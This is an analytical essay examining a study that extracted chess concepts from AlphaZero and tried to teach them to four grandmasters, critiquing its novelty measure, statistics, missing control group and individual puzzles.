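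Human chess knowledge has also changed since AlphaZero appeared. Doknjas, in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, describes how top grandmasters now prepare openings and find ideas with engines that AlphaZero inspired. The date of the human games therefore matters. Games from before 2018 would show what people knew without AlphaZero, but an idea missing from them may have become common since. More recent games would include ideas that players took from engines, so a concept that originally came from a machine could fail the novelty test. This second problem is less serious if the aim is to teach today's grandmasters, who do not need to be taught ideas they have already learned from engines.

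Schut and colleagues describe novelty as partly subjective and present the score as a more objective substitute. But their conclusion says that the spectral analysis (the rank comparison and the novelty score) provides evidence of superhuman knowledge, since AlphaZero's games encode features "not present in human games". The analysis is evidence that the two samples differ, but some of the extra features could come from long, uneventful endgames, and the calculation doesn't measure whether a feature helps anyone play better. Evidence that the concepts are useful knowledge has to come from the teachability test. Whether that knowledge was new to people is judged mostly from the reactions of the grandmasters, who described some of the positions as new or unnatural.

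### New combinations of old ideas

People who agree on all the measurements could still disagree about what should count as new. Schut and colleagues expect chess experts to recognise parts of their concepts, such as a sacrifice of material or a long-term weakness in the pawn structure. They argue that a concept may still be new because it applies these ideas in particular positions that players would normally think about differently.

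The paper also argues that a familiar-sounding description is no evidence that a concept is old. Any description in ordinary language has to use existing words, which carry existing ideas, so even a completely new concept would sound like a mixture of old ones. Such a concept might need a new term. The paper's method doesn't produce descriptions, which is one reason for preferring a numerical score.

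Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make this argument for AI systems in general in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Kim also co-wrote the AlphaZero study, whose concepts the three call "alien, but learnable". They respond to the view that existing language is enough because new knowledge is sometimes only a longer description combining things we already know. They accept that ordinary words may be able to describe any concept, but argue that the description may be long and cumbersome, and that people cannot easily build on an idea they have to spell out every time. Having the single word "house", for instance, lets us form "houseboat" and "courthouse".

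Being able to describe an idea is different from already having it. A fork in chess is a move that attacks two pieces at once. Anyone who knows the rules can understand this definition, yet a beginner who has never noticed forks learns something from it and plays better afterwards. An idea made entirely of known parts can therefore be new to a particular person, and in principle to everyone.

Under the argument from language, however, a critic cannot show that a concept is already known just by calling it "just a positional sacrifice", even when that description is correct. The argument also provides no evidence that the concept is new, so Schut and colleagues still need to show that players did not already use the combination.

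The test also depends on how specific a combination has to be, since almost every middlegame position is new if described in enough detail and every plan is old if described loosely enough. Press and Golubev's rules, which language models write as short programs, include examples of both. One branch of one rule combines both queens on the board, no bishops, at least two knights for the player to move, and advanced pawns clustered near the enemy king. Probably no chess book has a name for that, but it would be odd to call it a discovery. Press and Golubev also looked for the most unusual rules by measuring how much each one overlaps with the rules of other models. Among the more useful rules from four leading models, two had the least overlap. One detects pieces tied to defending or blockading passed pawns, and the other detects a knight with few safe squares or a bishop shut in by its own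 pawns. Strong players have known both ideas for generations, so a statistical measure can evidently rank a completely familiar idea as highly distinctive.

Hewitt and colleagues propose that a successful new word is general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to tell the listener something. Their example of a statement that is too broad is that AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage. This standard is also useful for chess concepts. By it, a new concept would have to guide play in many positions and lead experts to moves they would otherwise have missed. The novelty score measures neither, since it depends only on the direction of a vector and the activations from two sets of games.

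## The experiment with four grandmasters

After filtering the concepts, Schut and colleagues tested whether four grandmasters could learn them from puzzles. The published counts make it likely that the players really did better after studying AlphaZero's solutions, but we can't tell from the counts whether the players learned the particular concepts.

### The players

The published paper does not name the players and lists their scores under the numbers 1 to 4. Schut and colleagues thank four grandmasters in the preprint's acknowledgements: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

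The paper credits all four with world championship titles, but in different competitions. Kramnik took the main title from Garry Kasparov in 2000 and held it until 2007. Hou won the women's championship four times between 2010 and 2016. Vachier-Lagrave won the 2021 world championship in blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game.

At the time of the experiment, Kramnik was the only one of the four who had held the main world title. Gukesh was 17 when the preprint appeared in October 2023. He won the title in 2024 and became the youngest undisputed champion in history, according to ChessBase's *The young king faces his toughest challenge* (2026). Lichess' *2026 World Chess Championship Preview* (2026) gives 24 November 2026 as the start of his title defence against Javokhir Sindarov.

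Kramnik also knew AlphaZero's chess unusually well. He had co-written the earlier study of human concepts in its network, and he had used AlphaZero to explore alternative rules for chess with Tomašev, Hassabis and Paquet, who all co-wrote the later study. His familiarity with the program doesn't make his answers less valid.

### Three phases at home

The players worked at home, in three phases:

1. For two hours, they solved puzzles without help.
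2. For one hour, they studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. For two hours, they solved puzzles they had not seen before.

Each player received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in Phase 1 and four more in Phase 3. No two players received the same set of concepts. Schut and colleagues preferred to try many concepts because they couldn't know in advance which ones people could learn. As a result, nobody can compare two players on the same material, or separate a concept's difficulty from the ability of the one person who studied it.

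Three players had 12 puzzles in each phase, with about ten minutes per puzzle in Phases 1 and 3 and five minutes in Phase 2. The fourth had 16 puzzles in Phase 1, with about seven and a half minutes for each. The paper gives a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this counts the Phase 1 puzzles again in Phase 2. Three of the players saw 24 different positions, and the fourth saw 31 or 32.

The teaching material consisted only of moves. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a commentary published on the chess site Lichess, the solutions contained the main line and a few relevant variations. Schut and colleagues chose this format because it is simple and avoids the errors a generated explanation might introduce. It also resembles ordinary chess training, in which a coach sets puzzles on one theme, such as a particular kind of sacrifice.

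Unlike a coach's pupil, who usually knows which puzzles belong together, the grandmasters never saw labels for the concepts. If the puzzles came in mixed order, a player with 12 puzzles from three concepts could divide them into groups of four in 5,775 ways, and a player with 16 puzzles from four concepts could do so in more than 2.6 million. People can learn a pattern without explicitly sorting the examples, but the format made it harder to notice what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

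### From prototypes to puzzles

A prototype's activations satisfy the concept's inequalities, but it may still be a poor puzzle because the best move is obvious or several moves are equally good. Schut and colleagues therefore applied four further quality filters, listed in the preprint's appendix, before showing the players any positions, so the scores describe selected puzzles rather than typical positions in which the concept occurs.

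Within this set, they assigned puzzles to Phase 1 or Phase 3 at random. No one could therefore have put the easier puzzles in Phase 3 on purpose, though they could still have ended up there by chance.

### What counted as solved

The players wrote down their thoughts, and an answer counted as correct only if the player chose AlphaZero's move for a suitable reason. Without this rule, a player who narrowed a position down to three candidate moves and guessed would be right a third of the time, which is a higher score than the players got in Phase 1.

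The rule also requires someone to judge whether a grandmaster's reasoning matches a line that AlphaZero never explained, whereas moves alone could be compared mechanically. The paper's main text doesn't mention whether this person knew which phase an answer came from. The players could also have learned from Phase 2 what AlphaZero's lines look like and described their ideas in similar terms afterwards. Some answers might then have passed in Phase 3 that would have failed in Phase 1, even with the same move and the same understanding. Publishing the scores for moves alone would show how much this affected the results.

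A player who saw the right idea but carried it out with a different move scored zero, even if that move was nearly as strong.

### The scores

| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 (0%) | 5/12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4/12 (33%) | 7/12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3/12 (25%) | 5/12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6/16 (38%) | 7/15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13/52 (25%) | 24/51 (47%) | +22 |

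The percentages in this table follow from the published counts. For the fourth player, those counts give a gain of 9%, but Schut and colleagues print 6%. In the preprint, this player improves from 38% to 44%, and 44% fits 7 out of 16. The published version changed the denominator to 15, apparently without updating the gain, and its main text doesn't explain the missing puzzle.

The players' scores varied much more before the teaching (0% to 38% in Phase 1) than after it (42% to 58% in Phase 3). Player 1 accounts for five of the 11 additional puzzles solved, mainly because they scored zero in Phase 1. That score was probably partly bad luck, which would make their gain look larger than it was. Such luck can explain why some players gained more than others, but it doesn't by itself explain why all four gained, since nobody selected them for low Phase 1 scores.

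Of the 13 concepts, eight had more correct answers in Phase 3 than in Phase 1, three had the same number and two had fewer. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that people can learn most of the concepts. But each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so one more correct answer in Phase 3 is enough for a concept to count as improved.

### How strong the statistics are

The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls the gain statistically significant. Its counts confirm the average, because 11 additional puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85 per concept. They are incompatible with the standard error. (The calculations from here on use the paper's counts but do not appear in the paper. They treat the concept with the missing puzzle like the others.)

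The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of their number. For 13 concepts, a standard error of 0.12 requires a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the gains would have to lie close to their average of 0.85. But three concepts had a gain of zero and two had a loss of at least one puzzle, so five of the 13 were at least 0.85 away from the average, which is far too many for a standard deviation of 0.43.

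To find the smallest standard error that the counts allow, we make the gains as even as possible. Five concepts then gain two puzzles, three gain one, three stay the same and two lose one. The gains add up to 11, and their squares add up to 25. The variance is

(25 − 11²/13)/12 ≈ 1.31

so the standard deviation is 1.14 and the standard error is 1.14/√13, or about 0.32. The average gain would be 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with 7 in the published version. For 13 values, significance at the 5% level requires about 2.2, so the gain would still pass.

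The average gain might not be significant if the gains were less even. Suppose one concept gained four puzzles, another gained three, six gained one each, and the remaining five were as before. The total would still be 11, but the standard error would rise to 0.39, and the average would not quite be significant. Schut and colleagues do not release individual answers, for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't calculate the actual standard error.

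Other tests give a similarly mixed picture:

| Comparison | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Concepts that improved against concepts that declined (8 to 2) | 0.11 |
| Players who improved against players who declined (4 to 0) | 0.13 |
| All answers pooled (13/52 against 24/51) | 0.02 |
| Answers pooled without Player 1 (13/40 against 19/39) | 0.14 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the teaching had no effect. The first two rows are sign tests, which use only the direction of each change. It is hard to get a significant result from them with so few cases. With four players, the p-value is above 5% even if all four improve.

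Pooling the answers uses more of the data but assumes they are independent, and a player's answers about the same concept may be correlated. Under that assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 4 to 40 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a very large effect and with one too small to interest a grandmaster. There is no good reason to exclude Player 1, but the last row does so to show how much the pooled result depends on that player's score of 0 out of 12.

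Schut and colleagues use the phrase "statistically significant", but elsewhere in the paper they write that a larger study "is important to draw statistical conclusions". In its summary, their research group calls the experiment preliminary, which describes the evidence better than "statistically significant" does.

### Did the second set happen to be easier?

One possible confounder the paper mentions is that some puzzles may be harder than others. Because the researchers assigned the puzzles at random, we can estimate how often differences in difficulty alone would produce such a result.

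Suppose that the study session had no effect, and that Player 1 would have solved the same five of the 24 puzzles in either phase. A random draw of 12 puzzles for Phase 3 would include all five with probability

C(12, 5)/C(24, 5) = 792/42,504 ≈ 0.019

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Applying the same reasoning to all four players and combining the results gives a probability of roughly 3% for an overall difference at least this large in either direction. (This ignores the separate draw within each concept, for which the published data are too coarse.)

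This calculation doesn't assume that the puzzles were equally difficult or that the players were equally good, so it is the best evidence in the experiment that the improvement wasn't just due to which puzzles came second. But it can't show what caused the improvement, which could be anything that happened between Phase 1 and Phase 3.

### Practice and fatigue

Practice alone could have helped a little. By Phase 3, the players knew the format, how long they could spend on a puzzle, and how much reasoning to write down. They probably didn't become stronger at chess in general, since grandmasters have solved puzzles for most of their lives and the experiment added only a few hours of work.

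Other effects could have lowered the players' scores. If they did the phases close together, several hours of difficult analysis could have tired them. Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking. A player who has just seen a series of strange solutions may reject a natural move that is correct. This might explain one of the two concepts with lower scores in Phase 3, but with four puzzles in each phase, a drop of one could easily be chance.

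### Learning to expect strange moves

Priming is a more serious problem than practice. The natural move is usually right in a normal game, so a grandmaster has good reason to trust it. But these puzzles were unrepresentative, because the researchers had selected concepts more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. After studying the solutions for an hour, a sensible player would conclude that the natural move was often wrong in this test.

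Such a conclusion could explain the whole improvement. Suppose a player seriously considers two moves in every puzzle, one natural and one surprising, and AlphaZero's choice is the surprising move in half of the puzzles and neither move in the rest. If the player picks the surprising move half of the time, the score is 25%, as in Phase 1. If the player picks it 94% of the time after Phase 2, the score rises to 47%, as in Phase 3, even though the player has learned only which of the two moves to prefer. In real puzzles the player would also need to give suitable reasons, but a grandmaster who already seriously considers a move can probably do that.

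Schut and colleagues acknowledge that priming may explain part of the improvement, but reply that top players are arguably harder to prime than weaker players because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas in their analysis. This is a fair point about finding candidate moves, since a grandmaster doesn't need a hint to consider a quiet queen retreat or a sacrifice.

It is less convincing about choosing between candidates. Grandmasters adapt well to new information, and the Phase 2 solutions revealed a lot about what kind of answer the test rewarded. Their experience might even help them notice this faster. The paper provides no measurement that would settle the matter, and it describes the extent of the effect as unclear.

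### Learning AlphaZero's style

The grandmasters might also have learned AlphaZero's general style without learning the individual concepts. Its style is consistent across games, so a grandmaster who has just studied 12 or 16 of its plans may be better at predicting the next one, much as players preparing for an opponent learn what that opponent likes to play.

Becoming more familiar with AlphaZero's style differs from priming because it involves knowledge of chess, and it might make someone a better player. It would still be a weaker result than the experiment was designed to find. Sadler and Regan had described the broad features of that style in 2019, so a player who became more familiar with them would not necessarily have acquired anything from M−H. The concept vectors would also have been unnecessary, because players might have learned the same thing from any well-chosen set of AlphaZero's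 moves.

A general effect of this kind, such as learning AlphaZero's style or learning to expect surprises, is consistent with the players improving on eight concepts and not on five, because the samples are small enough for chance to explain the difference. Suppose the chance of solving a puzzle was 25% in Phase 1 and 47% in Phase 3 for every concept. With four puzzles per concept in each phase, the expected numbers of concepts with and without improvement are very close to the actual ones.

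| | Improved | No change | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Schut and colleagues | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Expected if every concept improved equally | 8.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Expected if no concept improved | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

The split therefore gives no reason to think that the players learned eight concepts and failed to learn the other five, since it would be expected from a single effect that applied to all 13. It doesn't refute concept learning either, because the players may have learned every concept about equally well. The experiment is too small to distinguish an effect that was the same for every concept from one that differed between them.

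### Knowing an idea and calculating it

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different objection, about the low scores in Phase 1. It questions how much the grandmasters learned about the concepts, and suggests that humans often know an idea and notice it in the position, but don't play the move because they miss something critical in the variations. Weighing several ideas against one another can also be harder than finding them. The grandmasters may therefore have known the concepts already and missed AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well than it does.

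The commentary supports this with one of the paper's puzzles, in which AlphaZero's bishop provokes a small pawn advance and then retreats. In the critical line, White stands better if the pawn has advanced and much worse if it hasn't. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but seeing that it decides this position requires long, exact calculation.

If this objection is right, we can learn little from a score of 25% in Phase 1 about which concepts the players lacked. The objection could also explain why they still missed more than half of the puzzles in Phase 3, after studying the concepts. But it doesn't explain why they improved, because nobody gets much better at calculating in an hour. Something must have directed their calculation towards better moves, whether a concept, a feeling for AlphaZero's style or a greater readiness to take odd moves seriously.

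One could separate the two difficulties by giving the players more help with calculation, for example by showing them the main continuations of two moves and asking them to choose between the moves. A player who knows the concept but miscalculates should do well on such a test even before Phase 2, while a player who lacks the concept should still have trouble judging the resulting positions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero's replies during the learning phase, which would also help them see why a natural move fails.

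### Did the concepts matter?

The grandmasters saw positions and moves, not the concept vectors. The vectors affected only which puzzles the grandmasters were shown and how the puzzles were grouped, so the experiment supports the vectors only if this selection and grouping made the lessons more useful.

The experiment includes no comparison that would tell us whether the players would have improved just as much if each group of eight puzzles had come from several unrelated vectors. A software mistake that swapped the concept labels could have produced such groups. The players would have received the same kind of material in the same format and noticed nothing wrong. If they had still improved as much, we could not attribute the improvement to the concepts.

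The experiment could also have tested more directly whether the players had grasped a concept. After Phase 2, they could have sorted new puzzles by concept, or picked the two out of three that shared one. Someone who had only learned to expect surprising moves would have no basis for doing this. Success would show that a human could recognize the concept, even if the player then failed to calculate the right move. Failure would be harder to interpret, because people often use patterns that they can't consciously identify.

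### The missing control

The most important addition would be a group that studied equally good puzzles with no concept in common. These puzzles would also come from AlphaZero's games and pass the same four quality filters, but each would come from a different concept vector, none of them used in the test. The group would also spend an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, then solve the same Phase 3 puzzles as everyone else.

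Priming, practice, and familiarity with AlphaZero's style should help both groups about equally. If the group with matching concepts improved more, that would be evidence that the players had learned something from the concepts themselves. Random positions from AlphaZero's games would be a less suitable comparison. Many would have obvious solutions, so players who studied them would get less practice at the kind of puzzle used in the test.

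The test with student networks at least included a comparison with training on random positions. The human experiment lacks even this simpler control.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) made such a comparison with beginners in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. They taught two basic tactics, forks and pins, to workers on an online platform. Everyone received the same puzzles in the same order, up to ten for practice and five for the test. When a participant made a mistake in practice, the program recommended the right move. One group got no explanation, another got an empty one such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one, such as that the move forks the king and rook.

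All three groups practised on the same puzzles and received recommended moves, so a difference in their test results could be attributed to the explanations. The empty explanations help separate the effect of useful information from the effect of receiving any explanation. For the grandmasters, puzzles without a shared concept would serve as a similar control.

Shymanski and colleagues also conclude that most explanations make users more satisfied, even when the explanations are poor. Their participants were very different from world-class players, but the finding is a reason not to treat the grandmasters' favourable comments about AlphaZero's ideas as a substitute for a control group, because a player can find a solution beautiful without getting better at solving other positions.

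### A larger experiment

A controlled experiment would need more answers than the original. If players scored 47% after studying the matching concepts and 25% after studying the control puzzles, the experiment would need about 70 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If half of the original improvement came from general effects, the control group would score 36%, and the experiment would need about 310 answers per group, or 26 players per group solving 12 puzzles each.

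Few people have held world titles, but there are many other grandmasters, and they may be able to learn some of AlphaZero's concepts. Results for players of several strengths would also test the assumption that only the very best can learn from M−H. If strong amateurs improved as much as world champions, the puzzles would probably be teaching something other than knowledge at the frontier of chess.

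A smaller study could use each player as their own control. A player with four concepts would study AlphaZero's solutions for only two of them, chosen at random, and then solve new puzzles from all four. General effects should raise the scores for all four concepts, and learning a particular concept should raise the scores for the two studied. This comparison would remove differences between players, which matter a lot when one person starts at 0% and another at 38%. However, two concepts may overlap, so studying one could help with the other.

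No one appears to have repeated the experiment with human players so far. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, which uses machine learning to find puzzles that help players improve, still calls the study pioneering and notes that few researchers have used the knowledge of superhuman chess programs to teach people. Poupart released the code for the work on Leela Chess Zero, but it is for extracting and interpreting concepts, not teaching them.

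Other researchers can't repeat the whole study, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. They could repeat the human part, since Schut and colleagues published all the prototypes they used in it. Researchers could show the same puzzles to new players and create control puzzles by mixing prototypes from different concepts. This would be a relatively easy way to find out whether the concepts contributed to the improvement.

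## The discovered concepts on the chessboard

Readers need to see the positions to understand what kind of ideas the grandmasters were asked to find, because the scores only measure how often they agreed with AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues discuss three of the puzzles in the published paper. Their 2023 preprint, subtitled *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, has more than a dozen, with AlphaZero's lines and the players' comments.

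Chess notation names each square by its column (a to h, from White's left) and its row (1 to 8, from White's side). Columns a to d form the queenside and e to h the kingside. The letters K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight. A move without a letter is a pawn move, and x marks a capture. For example, 37.Qc1 means that White's queen goes to c1 on move 37, and the dots in 9...h6 mark a move by Black.

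### Withdrawing from an attack

In the paper's first example, White's queen and rooks face a weakened black king on f8. Most players would take on h5 with a rook and keep attacking. The grandmaster given this puzzle also chose this, but expected no more than equality. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first row with 37.Qc1.

The attack on the king cannot break through, so AlphaZero moves its pieces to the queenside. In its main line, a rook joins the queen on the c column and the bishop goes to a4, where it attacks a pawn on c6. The play becomes forcing only after these moves. White advances a pawn to e5, attacking Black's queen, which moves to d5. The bishop takes the pawn on c6, attacking the queen again, and the queen captures the bishop. White's knight then moves from c5 to b3, attacking a rook on d4 and opening the column so that White's rook attacks the queen.

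The plan takes eight moves and gives Black plenty of time to respond, which helps explain why a strong player would distrust it. But Schut and colleagues say it is the only way for White to keep an advantage. They describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any such label oversimplifies. Switching an attack from one side of the board to the other is an old idea, but the hard part here was seeing that the existing attack could not succeed.

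### One concept in four puzzles

Another concept appears in four of the published puzzles, all given to the same grandmaster. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards.

In the first puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop with 9.Be3. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead, which invites Black to attack the bishop with the pawn move 9...h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. Both players have used one extra move, so the position is the same as after 9.Be3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

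This small difference decides one of the critical lines. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured. Black's other knight then moves from f6 to g4, opening the diagonal from the bishop on g7 to the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn (13.hxg4). Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, plus a pawn.

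White is better in the final position with Black's pawn on h6, but would be lost with the pawn on h7. This is probably because the capture on g4 opens the h column for White's rook. A pawn on h6 is then an unprotected target, whereas the king would protect a pawn on h7.

Black does not have to enter this line, and in AlphaZero's main line the queens stay on the board. The grandmaster also saw more ordinary reasons for 9.Bg5 after studying the solution. With the pawn on h6, Black's counterattack with ...f5 works less well, and White can later open lines by advancing a pawn to g5.

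In the second puzzle, White's king is on b1. The grandmaster wanted to advance a pawn to g5. AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a quiet move that keeps Black's knight out of e4, protects the pawn on f4 and prepares to advance a pawn to b4. That advance removes the pawn in front of White's own king. In the line the paper highlights, Black's queen captures the pawn with check, and White's king moves into the corner. White then sacrifices a knight on d5, which clears the third row so that a rook can move from h3 to a3 and attack the queen. When the line ends, White has lost a knight and three pawns for two pawns but still has the better position.

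According to the preprint, AlphaZero sets the general rules aside here "based on concrete analysis". This fits the objection in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* that the players may have lacked calculation rather than ideas. White never plays b4 in AlphaZero's main line. In both puzzles the sacrifice appears only in a side variation, so a player could find the right first move for simpler reasons.

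The two puzzles that the grandmaster solved after the teaching are quieter. In one, White plays 24.Bb3 to tie a black rook to the defence of a pawn before starting play on the other side of the board. In the other, Black plays 22...Bc6 to discourage White from advancing a pawn to f4. If White advances anyway, Black's queen goes to b7, behind the bishop, and both attack the pawn on e4. After Black takes on f4, White has to recapture with the rook, because recapturing with the g-pawn would lose the e4 pawn. The rook protects that pawn, but White is left with weak pawns.

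Neither solution requires a sacrifice, and both ideas are only a few moves deep, so these puzzles may have been easier than the first two. The improvement could also be luck. If the player would have solved the same two of the eight puzzles in either phase, a random split would put both in the second set 21% of the time (6 of the 28 possible pairs).

### What the players called new

The players' comments are the main evidence that the ideas were new to people, but in context some of these comments are about single moves rather than concepts. The published paper reports that the grandmaster called the idea in the second puzzle "useful" but "not natural". In the full comment, "useful" refers to the move 21.Qd2, and "not natural" refers to the pawn advance to b4.

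The phrase "something new" comes from a puzzle for a different concept, which Schut and colleagues associate with control of the centre and active pieces. Black's bishop is on g4. The grandmaster retreated it to h5, but AlphaZero moves it to f5 to control e4. Three moves later Black's other bishop goes to b4, the move the grandmaster called new. Black then exchanges this bishop for a knight and puts a knight on e4. In one continuation, Black next advances the g- and h-pawns without having castled.

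Conventional advice would be to keep both bishops and bring the king to safety first. But AlphaZero rates its main line as only "approximately equal", so a player who chose a more conventional move might not have been much worse off. On this concept, too, the player solved two more puzzles after the teaching. In one of them, they found a strong knight move but missed AlphaZero's follow-up, in which the other knight goes from the edge of the board back to its starting square and then to e2.

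In a third comment, by contrast, a grandmaster admired AlphaZero's solution but still regarded it as normal human chess. The comment concerned a different puzzle, in which the grandmaster sacrificed a bishop on h7, which leads to a draw. AlphaZero keeps the advantage by advancing a pawn one square with 18.f3. The grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional" and AlphaZero's move "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

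### Is there one idea behind the puzzles?

Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the player's own pieces. They concede that exactly what the examples have in common may not be clear.

Chess players who discussed the puzzles on Lichess had the same difficulty. One reader of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* could find no common theme in the two positions. Another suggested that the concept was sacrificing material to make space around the enemy king for an attack. This fits the most striking lines of the first two puzzles, but 24.Bb3 and 22...Bc6 sacrifice nothing. The commentator thought the concept was a mixture of simpler ones, and according to another comment it was too broad for a simple name.

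The official description fits all four puzzles, but it also fits many others. In two puzzles that apparently belong to a different concept, White plays 21.Nc5 to stop a pawn advance and 18.Rad1 to discourage another. Each move relies on a tactic and preserves White's space advantage. A reader could not tell from the description alone which of the two concepts these puzzles belong to.

One reader asked whether something that nobody can put into words is a concept or just a random mixture of information in the network. Strong players often find good moves by intuition and struggle to say why, so being unable to explain an idea doesn't prove that it isn't a concept. But as with the unexplained factors in AlphaZero's later layers, a person could hardly tell an unfamiliar concept from an accident of the method.

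A name would also make a concept easier to teach. Another reader pointed out that players learn to recognise pins, skewers and isolated pawns partly because they have names. A player who hears that a position contains a pin knows what to look for, whereas "improve your pieces and restrict your opponent's" applies to almost any position.

Press and Golubev judge a description by whether it generalizes to new positions. A good description of the 9.Bg5 concept would pick out the unseen prototypes and exclude other good quiet moves. It may be difficult to produce such a description automatically. When Press and Golubev asked leading language models to explain chess moves directly, the models often relied on superficial features of the board rather than ideas that apply to other positions.

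### Linking new concepts to familiar ones

Schut and colleagues try to interpret their concepts with a graph. Each node is a vector for either a new concept or a human-labelled one, such as a term from Stockfish's evaluation or a theme from the Strategic Test Suite. They estimate how the presence of one concept relates to the presence of others using regression, which fits weights to predict one quantity from others. Each edge has a direction and a positive or negative weight, which depends on how strong the relationship is and how often the two concepts occur together.

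For the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2, the edges with the largest weights connect it to space and recapture. The edge from the new concept to White's space is positive, and the edge back is negative. Schut and colleagues interpret this as a plan to gain space, which is more likely when White has little of it. The edges to and from recapture are both positive, perhaps because the plan often ends with White winning back material.

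This is a plausible reading, but it doesn't narrow the concept down much. Many plans in chess gain space, and captures and recaptures occur in nearly every game. The weights partly reflect how often concepts occur together, so concepts as common as space and recapture might rank highly for many new concepts that have little else in common.

The graph also contains 29% of all possible edges, so if they were spread evenly, a new concept would be linked to about 29 of every 100 human-labelled ones. With so many links, it's easy to find one that suits a puzzle, especially for someone who has already seen the solution. A stricter test would be to give chess players the puzzles for one concept and ask them to pick its graph from several.

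Student networks trained on one concept improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, which suggests that the graph's links reflect how the concepts are related. But this test cannot show that "space and recapture" is a good summary of any of the concepts.

### Preferring space to material

The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster seems not to have learned. It involves playing for space and active pieces while behind in material.

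In a puzzle given before the teaching, White is a pawn down and plays 33.g4. The grandmaster found this move and understood that Black's pieces were passive and that White could take time to advance on the kingside. However, they missed the queen move to g2 in AlphaZero's line, which supports the slow advance of the pawns.

In a new puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays 18.a4. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black can move a rook to c5 and try to hold on to the extra material. AlphaZero keeps pushing the pawn, to a5 and then a6, to weaken Black's pawns. If Black's bishop goes to f6, White moves a pawn to d4, which blocks the bishop's diagonal and attacks the badly placed rook on c5.

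Schut and colleagues conclude that the player did not learn the concept, which may be difficult or need more examples. One success and one failure are weak evidence for this. The player's answer in the first puzzle shows that they already knew how to play for space when a pawn down. In the second, they considered the right move but misjudged the position it leads to. Schut and colleagues report that in the final phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

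Such near misses could mean that the players had learned more than their scores reflect, or just that grandmasters consider many moves. To tell which, one would have to know how often the players mentioned AlphaZero's move before the teaching.

In the graph, this concept has a positive edge from rook activity and a negative edge to king safety. The negative edge fits the puzzles well, because AlphaZero advances pawns that shelter its own king in the first position and leaves its king in the centre instead of castling in the second.

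### A sound move that gives up winning chances

In another puzzle, Black is to move in a queen ending with a few pawns. The position is a draw if both sides play correctly. AlphaZero plays 58...g4, which exchanges a pair of pawns and soon allows Black to force a draw by checking White's king or keeping the queen active.

The grandmaster agreed that 58...g4 was sound but called it "practically definitely a wrong move" because it leaves Black no chance of winning. After a move such as 58...Qd2, Black runs no risk, and White still has to find the right moves to draw.

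Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose 58...Qd2 would win one game in ten against human opponents and draw the other nine. Its expected score would be 0.55, compared with 0.5 for 58...g4. Both moves draw against a perfect opponent, so AlphaZero, which learned by playing an opponent as strong as itself, has no reason to prefer either.

Under the experiment's scoring rule, however, a grandmaster would have scored zero for 58...Qd2, even though it was the better practical choice. Agreeing more with AlphaZero usually means playing better chess, but a grandmaster who learned to imitate it here would have become slightly worse at winning games against people.

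The preprint includes another drawn position, which Schut and colleagues present as a failure of their method for choosing puzzles. AlphaZero moves a rook to d1, while the grandmaster wanted to move a rook or the king to e1. White has many other viable moves, so a player can learn very little from AlphaZero's choice, and the filters should have excluded the position. If the grandmaster's answer counted as an error, as the scoring rule implies, it lowered their score before the teaching without revealing any gap in their knowledge.

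### Why AlphaZero might play differently

Schut and colleagues use these positions to draw general contrasts between AlphaZero and human players. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. It uses the whole board and changes plans easily. It often improves its position slowly where a grandmaster would look for forcing moves, and it plays as if its opponent would make no mistakes.

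They offer two explanations, both of which they call conjecture. The first is that people rely on rules of thumb. Beginners learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, and these rules may still influence which ideas an expert considers first. AlphaZero was never taught these rules, so it may connect ideas with positions more flexibly.

The second explanation is that AlphaZero and human players have different aims. AlphaZero looks for the best move against an opponent who knows and calculates as much as it does. Human players can exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy, so they may choose complications in a drawn position. This explains 58...g4 well. One could test the explanation by having AlphaZero search with a model of human replies in place of its own and checking whether it still forces the draw.

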